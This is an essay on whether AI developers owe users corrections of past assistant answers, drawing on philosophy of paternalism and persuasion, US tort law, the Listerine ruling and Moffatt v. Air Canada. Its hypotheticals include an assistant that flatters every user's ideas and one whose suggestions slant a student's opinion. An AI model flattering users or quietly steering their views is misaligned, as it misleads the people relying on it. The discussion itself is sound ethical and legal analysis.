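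The philosopher Jonathan Quong holds that the core of paternalism is a negative judgement of someone's ability to advance her own interests. *Paternalism at a Distance* raises the objection that when such a judgement is justified, it is hard to see how acting on it could be wrong merely because of its content. In the discovery case, the developer has good evidence that the man is judging his own proof badly, and recognising this need not wrong him. But it does not follow that the developer may do whatever would change the man's mind.

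### Persuasion at a company's scale

Mitchell and Douglas's *Wrongful rational persuasion online* (2024) looks beyond Tsai's account for what can make persuasion wrong. They say that A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if A brings this about only by giving B reasons, B adopts the attitude because she recognises some of those reasons, and A intends all of this. They list five ways in which influence, including rational persuasion, can be wrong: it can interfere with someone's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, harm her, or come from someone who lacks the standing to influence her. They treat each of these as a moral reason against the influence, which other reasons may outweigh.

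Claudia Mills gives the example of a politician who talks about jobs in a conservative town and mentions his support for gay rights only to another audience. Everything he says may be true, but he selects it for its effect on each group. A developer trying to reverse its assistant's slant could do the same with far more precision. If the assistant remembers that one user drives to work and that another's parents own a shop, it could tell the first about the cost of the charge and the second about lost customers. Each would hear true reasons selected to persuade her, and neither would learn that other users had heard a different case.

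In another example, Bertha has recently found out she is pregnant and is deciding whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, gives her excellent reasons for one choice, but Bertha hasn't asked for them or had time to think, and Alice doesn't know her well. Mitchell and Douglas argue that advice can also come too late, because challenging a decision someone has already made suggests they got it wrong and can fill them with doubt. They then imagine Alice as an internet celebrity whom Bertha thinks of almost as a friend. An algorithm has inferred Bertha's situation from her online activity and shows her Alice's videos, which makes Alice's advice both more influential and less appropriate.

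Mitchell and Douglas name five features of the online world that make wrongful persuasion more likely, more serious or more widespread. There is a vast amount of material, one person can reach millions, messages arrive almost instantly, algorithms can select the audience, and people are less inhibited than they are face to face. Most of these features would also be present when an assistant contacts users again to correct them. A mistaken or badly timed message could reach all 2,000 people who asked the same question. Mitchell and Douglas discuss only persuaders who have intentions and leave open whether algorithms can wrongfully persuade anyone, but a company that decides to change its users' minds has intentions.

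Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, replies that the online environment is what makes the persuasion wrongful. In Marin's example, someone looking online for a healthier diet can't judge how strong the competing reasons are, so something as minor as which side she happens to read first may decide the matter. The student saw the arguments for the charge first, while she was still undecided. A later message can give her the other side, but it can't let her start over and hear both sides together.

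### Correcting one's own mistake

Unlike Peter, who had never told Claire anything false, the developer can defend the correction by saying that the mistake was its own. A pharmacist who discovers that he printed the wrong dose on a batch of labels rings every customer who received one, including a retired professor of pharmacology. His calls don't imply that anyone is incompetent, because the fault was his and he owes them the right dose.

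A retraction in the medicine case can work the same way. The woman reasoned soundly from a false premise the assistant gave her. If the developer writes because it owes her a correction, the message doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition for paternalism and doesn't involve the distrust Tsai describes. It doesn't need even the slight distrust Galley finds in ordinary persuasion, because however capable she is, she has no particular reason to recheck an answer she accepted in good faith.

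This defence depends on motive, but a company's motives are often mixed, and an AI system may not have any. The rule that decides who receives the message is easier to examine. Selecting users who still support the charge, or whose chats suggest that they are easily led, requires an opinion about their judgement, while writing to everyone who received the false answer does not. A developer could still write first to people who take blood thinners, because being in danger does not imply poor judgement.

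In the essay case, none of the assistant's suggestions was false, so the developer has nothing to retract. But suppose one of them had overstated how much traffic fell when another city introduced a charge. The developer could then tell the student that the figure was wrong and withdraw it. This may weaken her support for the charge, but the defence still covers the whole message, because the developer would owe her the same correction if the error had run the other way or if she had ignored the figure.

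Disclosing influence also passes, but the wording matters more. Galley draws on an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, whose wife Maria praises the jasmine he is growing. If he wonders whether she said so only because she had found a coin in a vending machine, he treats her opinion as an effect of her surroundings and fails to take it seriously. Telling the student "you support the charge because of our assistant" does something similar to her, and it claims more than the developer knows. "Our assistant's suggestions favoured the charge" describes the assistant's behaviour and leaves her to decide how, if at all, that affected her opinion.

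Schroeder doesn't think such explanations always belittle people. If Maria criticises the jasmine after a bad day at work, blaming the bad day may be the kinder interpretation. The student might also be relieved to learn why she had so easily formed an opinion that had begun to puzzle her. But she is better placed than the developer to draw that conclusion.

Sending the student one argument for the other side is harder to classify, because it depends on what the developer is trying to achieve. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) describes persuasion as an intentional attempt to move someone's attitude in a particular direction. If the developer sends the best argument that the assistant left out, and has no stake in which side the student takes, it is not persuading her in this sense. The message corrects the assistant's omission and is close to a disclosure.

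If the developer sends the same argument in order to turn her against the charge, its debt to her no longer explains why it is doing so. Having moved her doesn't mean it owes it to her to move her back, because it doesn't know how far she moved, and it deprived her of a fair view of the question rather than a particular answer. To aim at an answer, it has to assume that she would go wrong if she were given only the missing information, which is very close to what Peter assumed about Claire.

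The attempt may also be disrespectful even if the developer thinks highly of her. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, considers beliefs that people keep largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, and that they or their friends treat as a sign of good judgement. A persuader who ignores those personal reasons is insensitive, one who mentions them is uncivil because he implies that the person doesn't hold the belief on its merits, and one who quietly works around them is manipulative. Marshall doesn't conclude that political persuasion is generally wrong, and he thinks fully informed, rational consent could plausibly remove the disrespect.

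His argument may not apply to the student, since she has only just formed her opinion. It would apply more strongly if she had joined a campaign for the charge and made friends there. Marshall extends it to some disputes outside politics, and the man in the discovery case seems to have a belief of the same kind. Being the person who solved the problem now matters to him, and he regards the proof as evidence of his ability. The developer can hardly tell him the proof fails without touching on both. But it can withdraw the assistant's praise and identify the faulty line without speculating about why he wanted to believe the proof.

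Repeated messages go well beyond what the developer owes the student. Once she has read and understood the disclosure, the developer has told her what only it could tell her. If it writes again, it presumably does so because she hasn't changed her mind, or because it doubts she will act on what she now believes. Both are forms of the distrust that Tsai describes, and the repetition makes that distrust obvious to her. The messages also keep interrupting her own thinking. The developer may reasonably send a second message if the first bounced, or if her reply shows that she misunderstood it. Those exceptions depend on whether she received and understood the message, regardless of what she thinks about the charge. Unwanted messages may wrong her for other reasons even when they express no distrust.

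### Paternalistic silence

A developer that says nothing to avoid being paternalistic may still be paternalistic, because Dworkin's definition covers omissions as well as acts. One of his standard examples is a doctor who keeps the truth about a patient's condition from her. Suppose the developer finds the error about the two drugs but doesn't tell the woman because the news would frighten her. It is withholding information she needs, without her consent and for her own good. If she has a right to that information, the developer's silence meets all three conditions, unlike the warning.

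Galley makes the same point with a less serious example from Seana Shiffrin. A man refuses to help his friend with a carpentry project because he thinks she relies on people too much and would benefit from working alone. Shiffrin thinks a flat refusal is paternalistic, but she would not call it paternalistic if he explained his reasons and persuaded his friend to do the project herself. A developer that left small mistakes uncorrected so that users would learn to check the AI's answers would be acting like the man who refuses without explaining.

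In one of Tsai's cases, silence is easier to defend. A woman's abusive former boyfriend comes to the door while she is out, and her roommate doesn't tell her, for fear she will go back to him. Tsai thinks their relationship can affect whether this is objectionable. The roommate may have seen what happened last time. A developer that hides an error from a user to protect her feelings has no such history with her. It also benefits from hiding the error, which is a reason to be suspicious of its concern.

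Silence can also come from doubt about whether someone can follow an argument. In Galley's main example, David is on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation when he starts talking to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David has all the evidence with him but says nothing, because he considers her incapable of responding to it. Galley argues that this is paternalistic, even though David leaves her alone and isn't trying to spare her anything, because he has put his judgement of her abilities in place of her own on a question that she is responsible for answering.

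Galley's argument concerns moral and political beliefs, so it covers the essay case. A developer that kept quiet about the slant because "users would only get confused" would treat the student as David treats Rebecca. The developer might instead cite the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which debriefing failed, but an average result doesn't show that this student couldn't use the information.

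A developer may stay silent for many reasons other than distrust or protection. It may be unable to identify the people who received an answer, or a user may have asked it not to write. In the iron case, it may decide that a remark about spinach isn't worth interrupting anyone's day. Whether silence interferes with someone's autonomy also depends on whether she has a right to the information. The woman on blood thinners has a strong claim to know, while the man with the spinach has a very weak one. Dworkin notes that if his conditions depend on such rights, calling an act paternalistic is partly a moral judgement.

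The wish to spare someone distress is most understandable in the discovery case. The man has told his family about his breakthrough, and learning that the assistant praised everyone's ideas will probably humiliate him. But if the developer says nothing, he may resign from his job because of praise the developer knows is worthless. The developer should tell him before he decides, and because the news may distress him, it should word the message carefully and perhaps have a person write it.

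## The duty to correct one's own errors and to warn

The developer may not be obliged to send a correction, even if it would be respectful to do so. Two duties could create that obligation. A duty to correct requires people who made a false statement to withdraw it once they know it is false, even if nobody is in danger. A duty to warn requires people to tell others of a danger, and it is strongest for those who helped create the danger.

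The medicine case involves both duties, which makes them easy to confuse. In the iron case nobody is at risk, so only a duty to correct could apply. A duty to warn can also arise without an error. Suppose the assistant's answer about the two drugs had matched the medical guidance of the day, and a later trial showed that the combination causes bleeding. The woman would be in just as much danger, even though the developer would have nothing to apologise for. The assistant can correct its statement by withdrawing it, but to warn her it has to tell her what could happen and what she should do.

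### Why an error creates a duty

One philosophical account holds that asserting something means taking responsibility for it. John MacFarlane, for example, argues that someone who asserts something is committed to retracting it if it proves untrue. A tour guide who tells visitors that a castle dates from 1150, then learns that the correct date is 1350, can't keep standing by the earlier date. But it's not obvious that he has to write to last month's visitors. Being ready to retract a claim when someone raises it is a much weaker requirement than finding everyone who heard it. This account therefore gives an assistant good reason to mention its earlier answer when the woman asks about her drugs again, but a weaker reason to contact her first.

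A language model may not be able to take responsibility for anything, but its developer can, because the developer offers the assistant to the public as a source of answers. Similarly, an encyclopedia's publisher corrects a wrong entry even if nobody now working there wrote it or ever believed it.

According to the legal philosopher John Gardner's continuity thesis, set out in *What Is Tort Law For?* (2011), the reasons behind a duty survive a failure to perform it and then favour the next best thing. Someone who promised to return a ladder on Saturday and forgot should return it on Sunday, because the owner still needs it to clear the gutters. If the owner has already paid a workman to clear them, covering the bill may come closer to what the promise was for. Gardner was explaining why wrongdoers owe compensation, but the thesis applies naturally to false statements. The developer had a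 reason not to tell the woman that her drugs were safe together, because she might rely on that statement and bleed. She is still relying on it, so the same reason now favours telling her the truth. In the essay case, the thesis likewise favours giving the student the fair view of the question that the slanted suggestions denied her.

The continuity thesis is harder to apply to a developer that took every reasonable precaution. If its duty was only to take care, it has met that duty and has no failure to make up for. But the duty to correct and warn has another ground, which does not depend on fault. A golfer who drives towards an empty green does nothing wrong, but if a walker then steps into the ball's path, the golfer has to shout. A spectator should probably shout too, but the golfer has a special reason to, because he hit the ball. In the medicine case, the developer is in the golfer's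 position, and a rival company whose assistant sees the bad answer in a screenshot is closer to the spectator.

### What US law requires

US law generally does not oblige strangers to rescue or warn one another, but it makes exceptions for people who have misled someone or put them at risk. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, sets out many of these rules in summaries called Restatements. Courts can reject them but often adopt them.

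Under section 551(2)(c) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a party to a business transaction must take reasonable care to disclose new information that it knows makes its earlier statement untrue or misleading, even if the statement was true, or the party believed it, when making it. This duty ends when the transaction is complete. For example, if a man tells a buyer that his cellar has never flooded, and it floods the week before the sale closes, he has to tell her.

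The rule would suit an assistant that sells things. If a shop's chatbot said a coat was waterproof and the shop then learned it wasn't, the shop would have to tell the customer before she paid. The rule fits the medicine case badly because the woman isn't buying ibuprofen from the developer. Another part of section 551 covers half-truths, which the suggestions in the essay case most resemble. But that part also applies only between parties to a business transaction, and the student isn't doing business with anyone over the congestion charge.

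Section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on physical and emotional harm is closer to the golfer's case. When someone's earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of a type of physical harm characteristic of that conduct, they must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm. This duty applies even if the earlier conduct was not wrongful. For instance, a driver whose car breaks down across a dark road must try to warn other traffic. The medicine case seems to fit, because serious bleeding is a characteristic risk of false advice about blood thinners. But a court would first have to accept that an assistant's words can count as such conduct. The discovery case probably falls outside the rule, because the man risks his savings and pride rather than physical injury.

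The most detailed of these rules is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), on warnings after a sale. A seller or distributor is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn if a reasonable seller would have given a warning, which requires that four conditions all hold.

| Condition | Medicine case | Iron case |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm | Met once the developer finds the fault | Not met, because the man has no shortage of iron |
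| The seller can identify the people to warn and reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk | Probably met if the chats still exist, since the assistant told these users the drugs were safe | The developer could find him, but there is no risk for him to know about |
| A warning can reach them, and they can act on it | Met, because the woman can stop taking ibuprofen and ring her pharmacist | A message could reach him, but he has nothing to do |
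| The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning | Probably met | Not met |

Invented figures show how the last condition works. Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 people who asked about the two drugs began taking both, and that 1 per cent of those 600, or six people, would have a serious bleed if nobody warned them. If a warning prevented two thirds of those bleeds, it would spare four people. Warning everyone would require searching old chats and sending 2,000 messages. The search would intrude on people's privacy, and the message would worry people who never took the ibuprofen, but it would take a great deal of either harm to outweigh four serious bleeds.

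The third condition affects what the developer writes. A woman who reads only that her medicines are dangerous together might stop taking her blood thinner, and stopping it suddenly can lead to a clot. An effective warning would tell her not to stop it on her own and to ask a pharmacist or doctor what she can take for her knee.

In the iron case, another user with anaemia might read the same sentence about spinach and stop taking the tablets her doctor prescribed. The developer therefore can't always tell from the false sentence alone whether it has to warn anyone. It has to consider who received the sentence and what they were likely to do with it.

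It is also uncertain whether section 10, which covers products, applies to an assistant's answers. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech* summarises a 2023 essay in which the law professor Jane Bambauer notes that product liability rules don't treat ideas as products when the harm comes from the meaning of the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot app could count as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. On that distinction, an assistant's tendency to flatter everyone looks more like a defect than a single false sentence about ibuprofen does. Section 10 might therefore apply more easily to the flattery in the discovery case than to the error in the medicine case, although the medicine case is far more dangerous.

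### The Listerine order

The closest legal precedent for making a company undo beliefs it created is *Warner-Lambert Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1977), an appeal court ruling by the D.C. Circuit about the mouthwash Listerine. In 1972, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Warner-Lambert of falsely advertising that Listerine prevented and cured colds and sore throats. According to the ruling, the company had made such claims since Listerine came on to the market in 1879 and had advertised directly to consumers since 1921. Viruses cause colds, and the bacteria that Listerine kills in the mouth play no part in them.

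The FTC ordered the company to stop making the claims. But by then many people believed them, and would presumably keep buying Listerine for their colds. The FTC therefore also ordered the company to include a sentence in its future advertisements saying that, "contrary to prior advertising," Listerine would not help prevent colds and sore throats or make them milder. Lawyers call this remedy corrective advertising.

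Under the test the court approved, the advertisements must have played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false belief about the product, and the belief must be likely to linger after the advertisements stop. Warner-Lambert's own market research supplied most of the evidence. About 70 per cent of consumers recalled colds and sore throats as a main theme of Listerine's advertising, and after six months without such claims the figure was still 64 per cent. One expert predicted that belief in the cold claims would stay at about 60 per cent for two years after they stopped. Another expected it to fall by no more than 5 per cent a year. The court found it peculiar for a company to argue that its commercials had no effect on people's beliefs.

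The test does not require anyone to show which customers held the false belief. This would help a developer that can estimate an average effect but can't tell how much any one user's beliefs changed. The correction ran in advertisements aimed at everybody, so it also reached people who had never believed that mouthwash cured colds.

The judges removed the words "Contrary to prior advertising". They thought the phrase could only attract attention or humiliate the company, and other parts of the order already ensured that people would notice the correction. In print, the correction had to be at least as large as the main text, and on television it had to appear on screen and in the soundtrack at the same time, with no music. The court thought humiliation might suit an egregious case of deliberate deception, but the record could support a finding that Warner-Lambert had acted in good faith.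 The shortened sentence states the truth about the product but does not mention the company's past conduct, so people no longer learn from it where their mistaken belief came from.

The duty to correct would last until the company had spent about ten million dollars on Listerine advertising, roughly a normal year's budget. Cutting the budget would only postpone the duty. Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine* reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the order stood.

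Good faith did not excuse the company from making the correction. The D.C. Circuit quoted an earlier Supreme Court decision, which held that a company commits a sort of fraud if it keeps what it gained by a false claim, "however innocently made". That reasoning fits the discovery case well. The man may keep paying for the assistant because he thinks it recognised his breakthrough, in which case the developer profits from a belief that the assistant's flattery produced. In the medicine case, the developer gains little or nothing if the woman goes on taking ibuprofen, so the argument for contacting her rests on the danger to her.

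Judge Robb dissented on the corrective advertising because he thought the FTC had power only to prevent future violations. He also objected that Listerine's truthful advertisements about bad breath would now have to carry a disclaimer about something else. The majority replied that even a truthful advertisement could continue the old deception if it built on a reputation the product did not deserve. It cited a baking powder company that had promoted its cream of tartar for 60 years, then switched to phosphate and kept almost the same label. The new labels were accurate, but the company still had to tell customers that their reason for buying the powder no longer applied.

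The Listerine order differs from re-contact because it was aimed at future consumers, who would see the correction in advertisements the company had chosen to run. The majority distinguished this from "public notification" directed at past consumers, which Congress in 1975 had allowed courts to order. The equivalent for an assistant would be to mention the error the next time the woman opens the app, rather than send a message to her phone. But she could have been taking both drugs for a month by the time she returns for a soup recipe.

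US agencies and courts have seldom ordered corrective advertising since the Listerine ruling. *Correcting Corrective Advertising* (Gupta, 2023) counts only two settlements that required it in the following two decades, one over petrol and one over eggs. The next contested case concerned Doan's pills, whose makers had claimed without proof that the pills were better than other painkillers for back pain. An FTC judge considered corrective advertising too "drastic", according to the appeal ruling published by FindLaw, but the Commission ordered it and the D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2000. A study had found that the belief in the pills' superiority persisted six months after the advertisements stopped. Commissioner Orson Swindle, in a dissent published by the FTC, called the evidence of a lingering belief "extremely weak" and far short of what the Commission had in the Listerine case.

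A developer would struggle to produce even that much evidence about its assistant. The experiments on AI persuasion mostly measured beliefs within minutes, so they do little to show whether a false belief would last for months. That hardly matters in the medicine case, because the woman takes the tablets every day and keeps acting on the answer.

### Whether the corrections worked

Armstrong, Gurol and Russ, in *A Comparison of the Listerine Corrective Advertisement with Specially Designed Corrective Messages*, tested the real television correction in a laboratory. Three groups watched misleading Listerine advertisements and then one of three corrections, mixed in with advertisements for other products. The researchers scored each person on three false claims, combining how strongly they believed each claim with how much it mattered to them. The average score fell from 8.1 to 3.1 in the group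 that saw the real correction. A correction attributed to the FTC lowered it from 8.2 to 2.4, but the difference between the two falls was not significant.

Outside the laboratory, the campaign did much less. Armstrong and colleagues cite two studies of its effect on the public. One found a 21 per cent reduction, after 18 months of corrections, in the false beliefs that mattered to people's choices. The other found that belief fell by 11 per cent and its importance to people by 6 per cent. Part of the fall might have happened anyway, since one of the FTC's experts had allowed for a decline of up to 5 per cent a year without any correction.

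The company had inserted the correction into an old commercial about bad breath. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that viewers who had seen the commercial many times didn't notice the new sentence, whereas people in a laboratory had to pay attention. They also point out that personal experience can seem to confirm a false belief. Most colds get better within a week or two, so someone who gargles during a cold can easily credit the mouthwash for the recovery.

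Research on cigarettes shows a similar gap. A court ordered US tobacco companies to publish corrections of their past claims about smoking, and the companies weakened the wording through more than 15 years of appeals, according to Gupta. *Can Corrective Ad Statements Based on U.S. v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2010) found in an experiment that proposed versions of the statements could strengthen people's beliefs about the harms of smoking. Researchers who followed the actual campaign found no significant effect on such beliefs, according to Walton College's *The Lingering Effects of Misinformation*.

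These campaigns tried to undo decades of advertising, while the medicine case involves a single answer given two weeks earlier. A message about a woman's own question is also harder to overlook than a sentence in a commercial. But the participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments resembled Armstrong's laboratory viewers, because they had agreed to take part and had to confirm they had read the notice. A developer would probably get weaker results from an email that its users may never open.

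### When a chatbot makes the false statement

Listerine's claims came from people in an advertising department. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to argue that a chatbot's claims should be treated differently. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction, and was refused.

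Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

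The decision concerns compensation for a false statement rather than a duty to correct one, but a correction might have helped at two points. Moffatt bought the outward ticket on 11 November and the return ticket on 16 November, relying on the same answer both times. If Air Canada had discovered the error on 14 November, a rule like section 551(2)(c) would have required it to tell him before selling him the second ticket. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Other passengers may have received the same answer, but the tribunal did not have to consider whether the airline should have looked for them, and it did not mention the question.

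Other courts may not follow the decision. A small-claims tribunal does not set binding precedent, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may have followed a fixed script rather than using AI. A company's statement about its own refund policy is also an easy case because the company sets that policy, whereas the woman in the medicine case asked a general assistant about something the developer does not control.

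Jasper Wong writes in *Counsel* magazine that it is entirely open in English law whether chatbot providers owe users a duty of care for negligent misstatements. He argues that they should, and expects the main difficulty to be deciding what the duty covers. A company that sells an "intelligent assistant" might be held to the standard of a human secretary. He thinks a general disclaimer shouldn't remove the duty entirely, just as it wouldn't for a person who gave detailed medical advice for a fee, but that a provider shouldn't be responsible for everything a user can trick a chatbot into saying.

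Bambauer would start from the opposite presumption. She suggests that US courts should at first treat AI output like search results or the mass media, where people harmed by false information usually can't sue for negligence. The answer could change for a specialised medical or financial system that stands in for a professional, so the woman's claim might depend on whether she had used a general assistant or one sold as a health adviser. If the developer owed her no duty of care over the original answer, it would be harder to show that the law obliges it to correct that answer, although section 39, which does not depend on fault, might still apply.

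### Notices about past output

Regulators have required some companies to write to customers they misled. In 2021, a court approved a settlement with companies that had sold prisoners' families "unlimited" calling plans that provided no call minutes. As Gupta describes, the companies had to correct the claims by email to past customers and on their websites for two years. This is much closer to re-contact than the Listerine order was.

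The FTC used a similar remedy against Workado, an AI company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed that the tool was more than 98 per cent accurate, according to the Federal Register (2025). The National Law Review reported that independent testing found it 53 per cent accurate on general text, and an official quoted by the FTC compared it to "a coin toss". The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool to classify only academic writing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that the Commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025. The order requires Workado to stop making claims it can't support and to email eligible customers about the order and the settlement.

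The false statement in that case was the company's claim about its tool, and the order, as the FTC describes it, does not require Workado to revisit the tool's individual verdicts. Suppose the tool had wrongly labelled a freelance writer's article as AI-generated when an editor checked it. An email about the settlement might lead her to doubt the tool, but she would have to work out for herself that it had been wrong about the writer, and she might have dropped him months earlier. The email would disclose a problem with the tool's reliability, but the editor and the writer may need a retraction of the verdict on his article.

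State officials have asked for something much closer to a duty to correct past AI output. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reports that attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, about such outputs on 9 December 2025. The attorneys general linked chatbots to several deaths, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut and two teenage suicides. They wanted companies to notify users promptly, clearly and directly "if they were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs", according to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*. PYMNTS reports that they also wanted companies to recall products if they could not control these outputs.

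The demand would fit the man in the discovery case almost exactly, but it would also cover many other users, because an assistant that flatters one user has probably flattered most of them to some degree. Unless "potentially harmful" sets a fairly high bar, a company would have to send the notice to nearly everyone. Most recipients would have only a minor belief to correct, such as too high an opinion of a cover letter, and the man could easily assume that his notice was about something equally minor.

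Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains that the attorneys general maintain that existing state law requires companies to warn users of applicable risks. They can sue to enforce that view, but their letter does not settle what the law is, and the attorneys general of California and Texas were not among the signatories listed in Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires regular reminders to children that they are talking to an AI, but these reminders do not address earlier conversations.

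No US court or legislature appears to have established a general duty to tell users that a past AI answer was wrong. A developer that warned the woman in the medicine case would be acting on a strong moral duty and a plausible legal one. If it wrote to the man who likes spinach, it would be doing more than any of these legal rules requires.

### Where the duty runs out

The iron claim is false, so the developer has some reason to withdraw it. But that reason is weak when the false belief has no practical effect, and an unwanted message can easily be worse for the user than the mistake. A public list of corrections, like those in many newspapers, would let the developer withdraw the claim without interrupting anyone. The assistant could also mention the correction if the man asked about iron again.

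The duty also weakens when people stop relying on the false statement. Under Gardner's thesis, the developer should do what still serves the original reasons, and a correction may eventually stop serving them. Once Moffatt had paid for both flights, learning the true policy could not lower the fares, and the tribunal ordered damages. Gupta reports that a US court refused to order corrective advertising in a dispute between two companies, partly because there was no proof that consumers were still being deceived. But people may stop relying on a statement only temporarily. If the woman's knee has healed and she has stopped taking ibuprofen, she is out of danger for now, but she will probably take the same tablets the next time it hurts. The developer should still tell her, though a day's delay now matters less.

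A duty to correct also requires an error. Under the Listerine test, that error must be a false belief, but the student's support for the charge is an opinion that well-informed people share. US courts are especially wary of making companies take sides on such questions. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require lawyers to disclose certain costs in their advertisements, partly because the information was factual and uncontroversial. The developer has a moral reason to tell the student that the assistant's suggestions favoured the charge, which is also a factual statement, but no comparable reason to tell her that the charge is a bad idea.

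Even true and useful warnings lose their value when people receive too many of them, a problem known as warning fatigue. Prescribing software, for example, alerts doctors to dangerous combinations of drugs. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Some of those overrides were right, because many alerts don't apply to the patient, but people who dismiss irrelevant warnings all day can easily dismiss an important one.

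An assistant that reported every error could quickly lead users to ignore its notices. Suppose a user asks ten questions a day, and the developer later finds an error in one answer in every hundred. She would get about 36 notices a year. If one error in a hundred were dangerous, she would be warned of a dangerous one roughly every three years, after about a hundred notices about minor errors. By then she would very likely have stopped reading them.

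Model updates make the problem worse, since a new model may improve on thousands of old answers at once. The commentary to section 10 says of a similar problem with machinery that if every design improvement created a duty to warn owners of older versions, the burden on sellers would be unacceptable. A better answer doesn't show that the previous one was false, let alone dangerous, so a developer has to decide which differences are worth a message. If the developer interrupts users only for serious and continuing risks, the woman is more likely to notice the message about her blood thinner. Lesser corrections can go in a log in her account for her to read if she likes.

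## The right to be left alone

Some users will want no correction messages at all, however carefully a developer chooses which mistakes deserve one. They could appeal to a right to be left alone, a claim not to be addressed or intruded upon without their consent. Lawyers have used that phrase since the nineteenth century for several different claims, and a correction can respect one while infringing another.

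### From newspapers to the mailbox

Two Boston lawyers, Warren and Brandeis (1890), made the phrase famous in *The Right to Privacy*, where they credited it to a judge named Cooley. They worried about gossip columns and new cameras that could photograph people without their knowledge. English courts already stopped people from publishing others' private letters, even worthless ones. One court had even forbidden anyone to publish a description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. Warren and Brandeis argued that property could not explain such rulings, because someone who wants to keep a diary private isn't protecting its market value. They thought the courts were protecting an "inviolate personality", and that the same principle should cover a person's face, sayings and home life.

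The right to be left alone is a right against publicity. A newspaper infringes it by printing a woman's letter, but a stranger does not infringe it by writing to her. In the medicine case, it would matter if the warning appeared on a shared phone. Warren and Brandeis thought that neither truth nor good intentions should excuse publishing private facts, although they made an exception for people carrying out a legal or moral duty. The developer can mostly avoid the problem by not naming the drugs until the user opens the app.

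A right to turn away someone who wants to talk to you comes from later cases. In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of a Jehovah's Witness who had gone door to door in an Ohio steel town with leaflets for a religious meeting. A local court had fined her ten dollars because the town made it a crime to ring a doorbell to hand out leaflets. The town had sensible reasons for the rule, since many residents worked at night and slept by day, and burglars sometimes posed as canvassers. The householder who took her leaflet was also more irritated than pleased. The Court still struck down the rule because it replaced each householder's judgement with the community's and punished callers even when people were glad to see them. The town could instead punish callers who ignored a householder's request to stay away.

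Householders gained a similar power over their post in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rowan v. Post Office Dept* (1970). Complaints about sexual advertisements had risen from 50,000 to 250,000 a year, and Congress had passed a law under which anyone who received such an advertisement could have the Post Office order the sender to stop writing and delete their name from its mailing lists. A lower court thought the order covered only similar advertisements. The Supreme Court held that it covered all further mail from the sender, since otherwise people would have to keep checking what arrived and officials would have to judge its content. No official could review the recipient's opinion of the advertisement, so a household could use the law to stop a dry goods catalogue. The Court admitted that people would miss some arguments they ought to hear, but held that "no one has a right to press even 'good'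 ideas on an unwilling recipient".

Under both rulings, each recipient, rather than the state, decides which senders may keep contacting them. A sender may make a first approach but must stop if refused. A developer that followed this rule could tell the student in the essay case that its suggestions had favoured the charge. If she then asked for no more messages, it would have to stop, even if she gave no reason and its next message would have been fairer or better argued. The orders in *Rowan* also bound a sender's agents, so the developer couldn't switch to email once she had silenced the assistant.

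Both rulings concern what governments may do, so neither gives a user a claim against a developer. In 1951 the U.S. Supreme Court let a town decide for all its residents when it upheld an ordinance in Alexandria, Louisiana, against uninvited door-to-door selling. Police there had arrested Jack Breard for selling magazine subscriptions. Yet according to FIRE's *Martin v. City of Struthers*, the Court later struck down limits on door-to-door religious preaching in a case from the village of Stratton. Towns can apparently shut out salespeople more easily than preachers. A correction from a company falls between the two, because it sells nothing but may protect the company's reputation.

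### Contact, facts and influence

A person who asks to be left alone may be asking other people not to contact her, not to tell her a particular fact, or not to try to influence her thinking. *Martin* and *Rowan* deal only with contact. A householder may turn a caller away regardless of what the caller's leaflet says.

One kind of intrusion can happen without the others. An assistant that messages a user to ask her to rate last month's chats is contacting her without giving her any information. When an assistant adds a correction to the woman's soup recipe, it gives her a fact she didn't ask for, but in a conversation she started. The assistant in the essay case influenced the student's thinking while she was using it by choice, and none of its messages was unwelcome.

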